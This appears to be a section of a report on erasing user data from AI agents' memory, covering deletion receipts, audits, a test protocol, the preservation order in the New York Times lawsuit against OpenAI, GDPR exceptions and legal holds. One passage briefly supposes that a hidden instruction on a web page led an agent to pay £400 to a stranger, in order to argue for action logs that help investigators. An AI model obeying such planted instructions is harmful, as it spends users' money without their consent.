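A deletion receipt is the operator's statement of what it deleted and when. A digital signature can prove who issued the receipt and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true or complete. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the software checked every time that the original record was gone, yet the summary still contained the secret. A receipt for Alice's message is therefore of limited use unless it also covers the derived items, search indexes and change histories, and gives the date by which the last backup will expire.

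The receipt shouldn't contain the door code, or even an ordinary hash of it, because anyone could hash all 100,000 five-digit codes and find the match. A random identifier for each deleted item avoids this problem.

Storage inspection means searching the files themselves, which can reveal copies that the agent no longer uses, such as the secrets left in mem0's database after an ordinary delete. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents and found that deleting a memory file left its text in the session transcript. An inspection therefore has to include transcripts, caches and backups as well as the memory store.

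Finding 74200 in a file proves that the code survived, but not finding it proves only that those digits aren't in the places searched, in a form the search can match. A search for exact text would miss the code in an embedding or in encrypted data, and inspection can't rule out that someone kept an old decryption key.

An outside audit reduces the need to trust the operator's claims. An audit without internal access, like the one in FORGETMENOT, can prove that an assistant still reveals deleted information, but it can't locate the copy or rule out others in backups. Auditors with access to the software and storage can also compare receipts with the files, trace the lineage of a deleted item, and restore a backup to see whether the operator reapplies deletions. They can make the test more realistic by planting canaries in accounts that the operator's staff can't distinguish from real ones.

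An audit covers one version of a system, and the system may change the following week. Goel and colleagues propose a standard document, the Agent Memory System Card, that describes how a memory system works and can include its test results. If the operator updates the card with each new version, users can at least see which version the auditors tested.

### A test for the door code

An operator could test its handling of Alice's request as follows, using invented codes instead of her real one:

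1. Open accounts A, B and C and have the same conversations in each. Give A and B a random five-digit code, and make a neutral remark in C.
2. Let the agent write its usual facts, summaries and profile entries. In a new session, check that A and B can use the code to fill in a delivery order.
3. Delete the code from account A. Test a typed request and the delete button with separate sets of accounts, because they may work differently.
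4. Ask all three accounts for the code immediately, and again when the promised deletion period ends. Use new sessions that can't save to memory. Include direct questions, indirect questions and a delivery order, and check the tool instructions as well as the replies.
5. Check that account A still has the facts it should have kept. Then give it a new code and check that it can learn it.
6. Search the files for the old code and for every item derived from the message that contained it. Restore a backup on a separate machine and repeat the search after the operator has reapplied its deletions.
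7. If the company trains models on user chats, test the weights separately, including after further training and compression.

One successful run is weak evidence, so the operator should repeat the test with different codes and wordings. If none of n independent codes comes back, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3/n

with 95% confidence. Thirty successful deletions are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%. This applies only to cases like the ones tested. Three hundred door codes reveal little about whether the agent can forget Ben's illness, which it may have described in many different ways.

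## Legal duties to keep data that users delete

A lawsuit, a tax rule or a financial regulation can require an operator to keep data that Alice has asked it to delete, such as her door code, even if it can erase every copy. In the best-known example, a US court hearing a copyright case made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

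In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduces them for people who haven't paid. Other news publishers brought similar cases. The evidence that ChatGPT reproduces articles would be in its conversation logs, some of which OpenAI was deleting.

In US civil cases, a company that faces a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant material (a legal hold). In January 2025 the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to make it keep all its output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't say whether it would. In her *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted",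 even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI argued that the publishers could take a sample from the tens of billions of conversations it still had. Wang's *Order* of 16 May, which refused to reconsider the first order, explains why a sample might not be enough. It describes a hypothetical user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If many users did this, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying.

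In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence of such behaviour, and that complying with the order would take months of engineering and override its users' privacy choices. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

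Comparing deleted chats with retained ones would test that inference. *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the related cases, includes terms for randomly sampling the segregated data of US users. The public version of a later court filing blacks out what OpenAI found when it searched deleted chats.

According to Lightcap (2025), *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API, through which developers use OpenAI's models in their own software. OpenAI had to keep deleted and temporary chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days. If Alice's agent ran on the ordinary API, the order covered her messages even if she had never used ChatGPT. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers whose contracts ruled out retention.

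Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang said in May that the order was "not forever". That October, the court approved an agreement between the two sides, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Under the agreement, OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts associated with website domains that the publishers had listed.

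In an update that month, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it would not give the data to the Times or the court "at this time". The period starts before the order, presumably because chats deleted in mid-April had not yet reached the end of their 30-day retention period in mid-May. A chat that someone in the United States deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist.

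### Orders and accusations in 2026

Chats that users had not deleted were more exposed. The court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles.

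In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and for continuing to delete some while the preservation order was in force. They allege that these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations. They want the court to find that the logs showed, or would have shown, widespread copying, and to tell the jury so.

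These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion omits much of the testimony behind them. But it quotes Wang saying in February 2026 that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine practices in a large lawsuit, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

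OpenAI's own account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, has entries up to 30 October 2026 and lists no ruling on the motion. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the copyright question was also undecided on 2 November.

### Exceptions to the right to erasure

Under the GDPR, Alice's right to erasure has five groups of exceptions, set out in Article 17(3):

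| Reason for keeping the data | Example involving an agent |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | A journalist's agent has notes for an article about someone who wants them erased |
| A legal obligation under EU or national law, or an official task | A shop has to keep the invoice for an order that an agent placed |
| Public health | A health authority's agent collects reports of a medicine's side effects |
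| Public archives, research or statistics, if erasure would prevent or seriously impair the work | A university is studying transcripts of agents at work |
| Legal claims | A customer disputes a payment that an agent made |

Each exception covers only the processing necessary for its purpose. The duty to keep an invoice, for instance, doesn't justify keeping the conversation that led to the order.

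An order from a US court is not an obligation under EU or national law. A company that received one would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims and show that it needed the European users' data for the case. That is difficult when an order covers every deleted chat. The October agreement includes no reason for releasing the European data, but this conflict is a likely one.

### Logs required by the AI Act and other rules

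The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). The companies that supply and use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that books couriers probably would not. For high-risk systems, Article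 12 requires a record of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but this record need not include every word of a conversation.

Some industries, such as finance, have stricter rules. US securities brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years. Investment firms in the EU must keep calls and messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. If an agent sends those messages for a firm, the firm must archive them for the required period, even if it has set a shorter one for the agent's memory.

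AI companies also keep some chats for safety, mostly under their own policies rather than because the law requires it. Anthropic, for example, keeps flagged consumer chats for two years and their safety scores for seven. Otherwise, someone who asked for help with a weapon could delete the chat and try again, and the company would have no record of a pattern. But Article 17(3) of the GDPR doesn't list safety as a separate exception. For a European user, the company has to show that it still needs the chat to prevent misuse, which is harder if its software flagged a harmless conversation by mistake.

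### Recording an action without its content

Suppose Alice's agent sends £400 to a stranger. She may have asked for the payment, the model may have made a mistake, or a web page may have contained a hidden instruction. To find out which happened, an investigator needs a record of what the agent did and read. If that record disappears as soon as Alice presses delete, the operator may never find the cause, and if it was a web page, the same page could trick other users' agents.

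The operator can meet much of this need without keeping the conversation. A log can record the time, the tool, the recipient, the amount, whether Alice approved the payment, and random identifiers for the inputs the agent had read. These records are enough to trace the money and find other agents that paid the same account.

A log of actions isn't enough to show the wording of the hidden instruction. It also couldn't have settled the dispute between the Times and OpenAI, which was about the text of ChatGPT's answers. A reasonable compromise is to keep the log for longer and the content only briefly, but to keep the content longer when there is an incident to investigate. In this case the operator could keep the malicious web page and still delete Alice's messages.

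### Keeping a payment record and deleting the prompt

Suppose Alice writes to an AI agent, "Send a courier to my flat on Thursday. The door code is 74200, and I'm in hospital until Friday." The agent books the courier, and its operator, a British company, charges her card £18. A week after the delivery, Alice deletes the conversation.

UK tax rules require the company to keep its accounting records for six years from the end of the financial year. Customers also have up to 13 months to report a payment they didn't authorise. The operator could therefore divide the data like this:

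| Data | After Alice's request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date, amount, courier company and invoice number | Keep for the tax period | Accounting rules |
| Time at which Alice approved the £18 | Keep for 13 months | She could dispute the payment |
| Alice's message, the agent's reply and the delivery instructions | Delete | The delivery is over |
| Summaries and profile entries that mention the code or the hospital | Delete, or rewrite without them | They came from the deleted message |
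| Random identifier of the deleted message | Keep with the approval | It links the payment to a request without revealing the text |

This works only if the payment record has no details from the prompt. A model asked to describe the expense might write "courier while customer in hospital", so ordinary software should fill in the record from the payment company's confirmation instead.

This also keeps the record readable if each item's encryption key depends on its sources, because the payment company's confirmation is a separate source item that can be decrypted without the key to Alice's message.

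### Limiting and pausing

A legal hold affects fewer people if it specifies whose data it covers, what the data is for, who can see it and when the hold ends. The OpenAI case shows how much these limits can change:

| Limit | Order of May 2025 | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Users of the covered services worldwide | For new data, only accounts linked to the listed domains; for data already held, nobody whose requests came from the exempt European countries |
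| Purpose | OpenAI's legal obligations, according to the company | The same |
| Access | A small, audited legal and security team, according to OpenAI | The same |
| End date | None; "until further order of the Court" | 26 September 2025 for most new data; none for data already held |

If Alice disputed the £18 payment, her operator could make the hold much narrower. It might keep only the messages and records about that booking, let only two named lawyers read them, and review the hold every three months. The agent doesn't need the held copy, so the operator should still remove the data from the agent's memory and search index and keep it out of training.

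The operator must also be able to pause deletion. A nightly job that removes expired items could destroy evidence before the legal department has read the complaint. Each deletion process, including backup rotation, should therefore check a list of current legal holds before it runs.

Pausing matters most for key destruction, which nobody can reverse. Before destroying a key, the operator can copy the items on hold and encrypt the copies under a separate key that only its lawyers can use. It can then destroy October's key on schedule even if one October message is on hold. If summaries of that message are also on hold, the operator has to copy them too, because destroying the message's key may make them unreadable. When the hold ends, the operator destroys the separate key without waiting for Alice to ask again.

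### Contracts without retention

A legal hold can preserve only data that exists. OpenAI never logs prompts or answers for customers with zero-data-retention contracts, so the order did not affect those customers, according to Lightcap. Temporary chats are less protected because OpenAI normally stores them long enough for a court order to apply.

ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt from the preservation order even though its conversations can be stored. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI says it doesn't have possession, custody or control of those logs. The business customer decides how long to keep them, so a court might order the customer to preserve them instead.

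A zero-retention contract covers only the company that runs the agent's model. The developer's software may still save Alice's message, the facts extracted from it and the daily summary, and a court can order the developer to preserve them. A securities broker with such a contract also needs its own archive to comply with the rules on business communications.

In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data or keep it longer than necessary. A short retention period would have left OpenAI with far fewer chats to hand over. But a company has to adopt that period before a dispute arises. If it stops logging relevant conversations after someone sues, a court may treat the change as a failure to preserve evidence.
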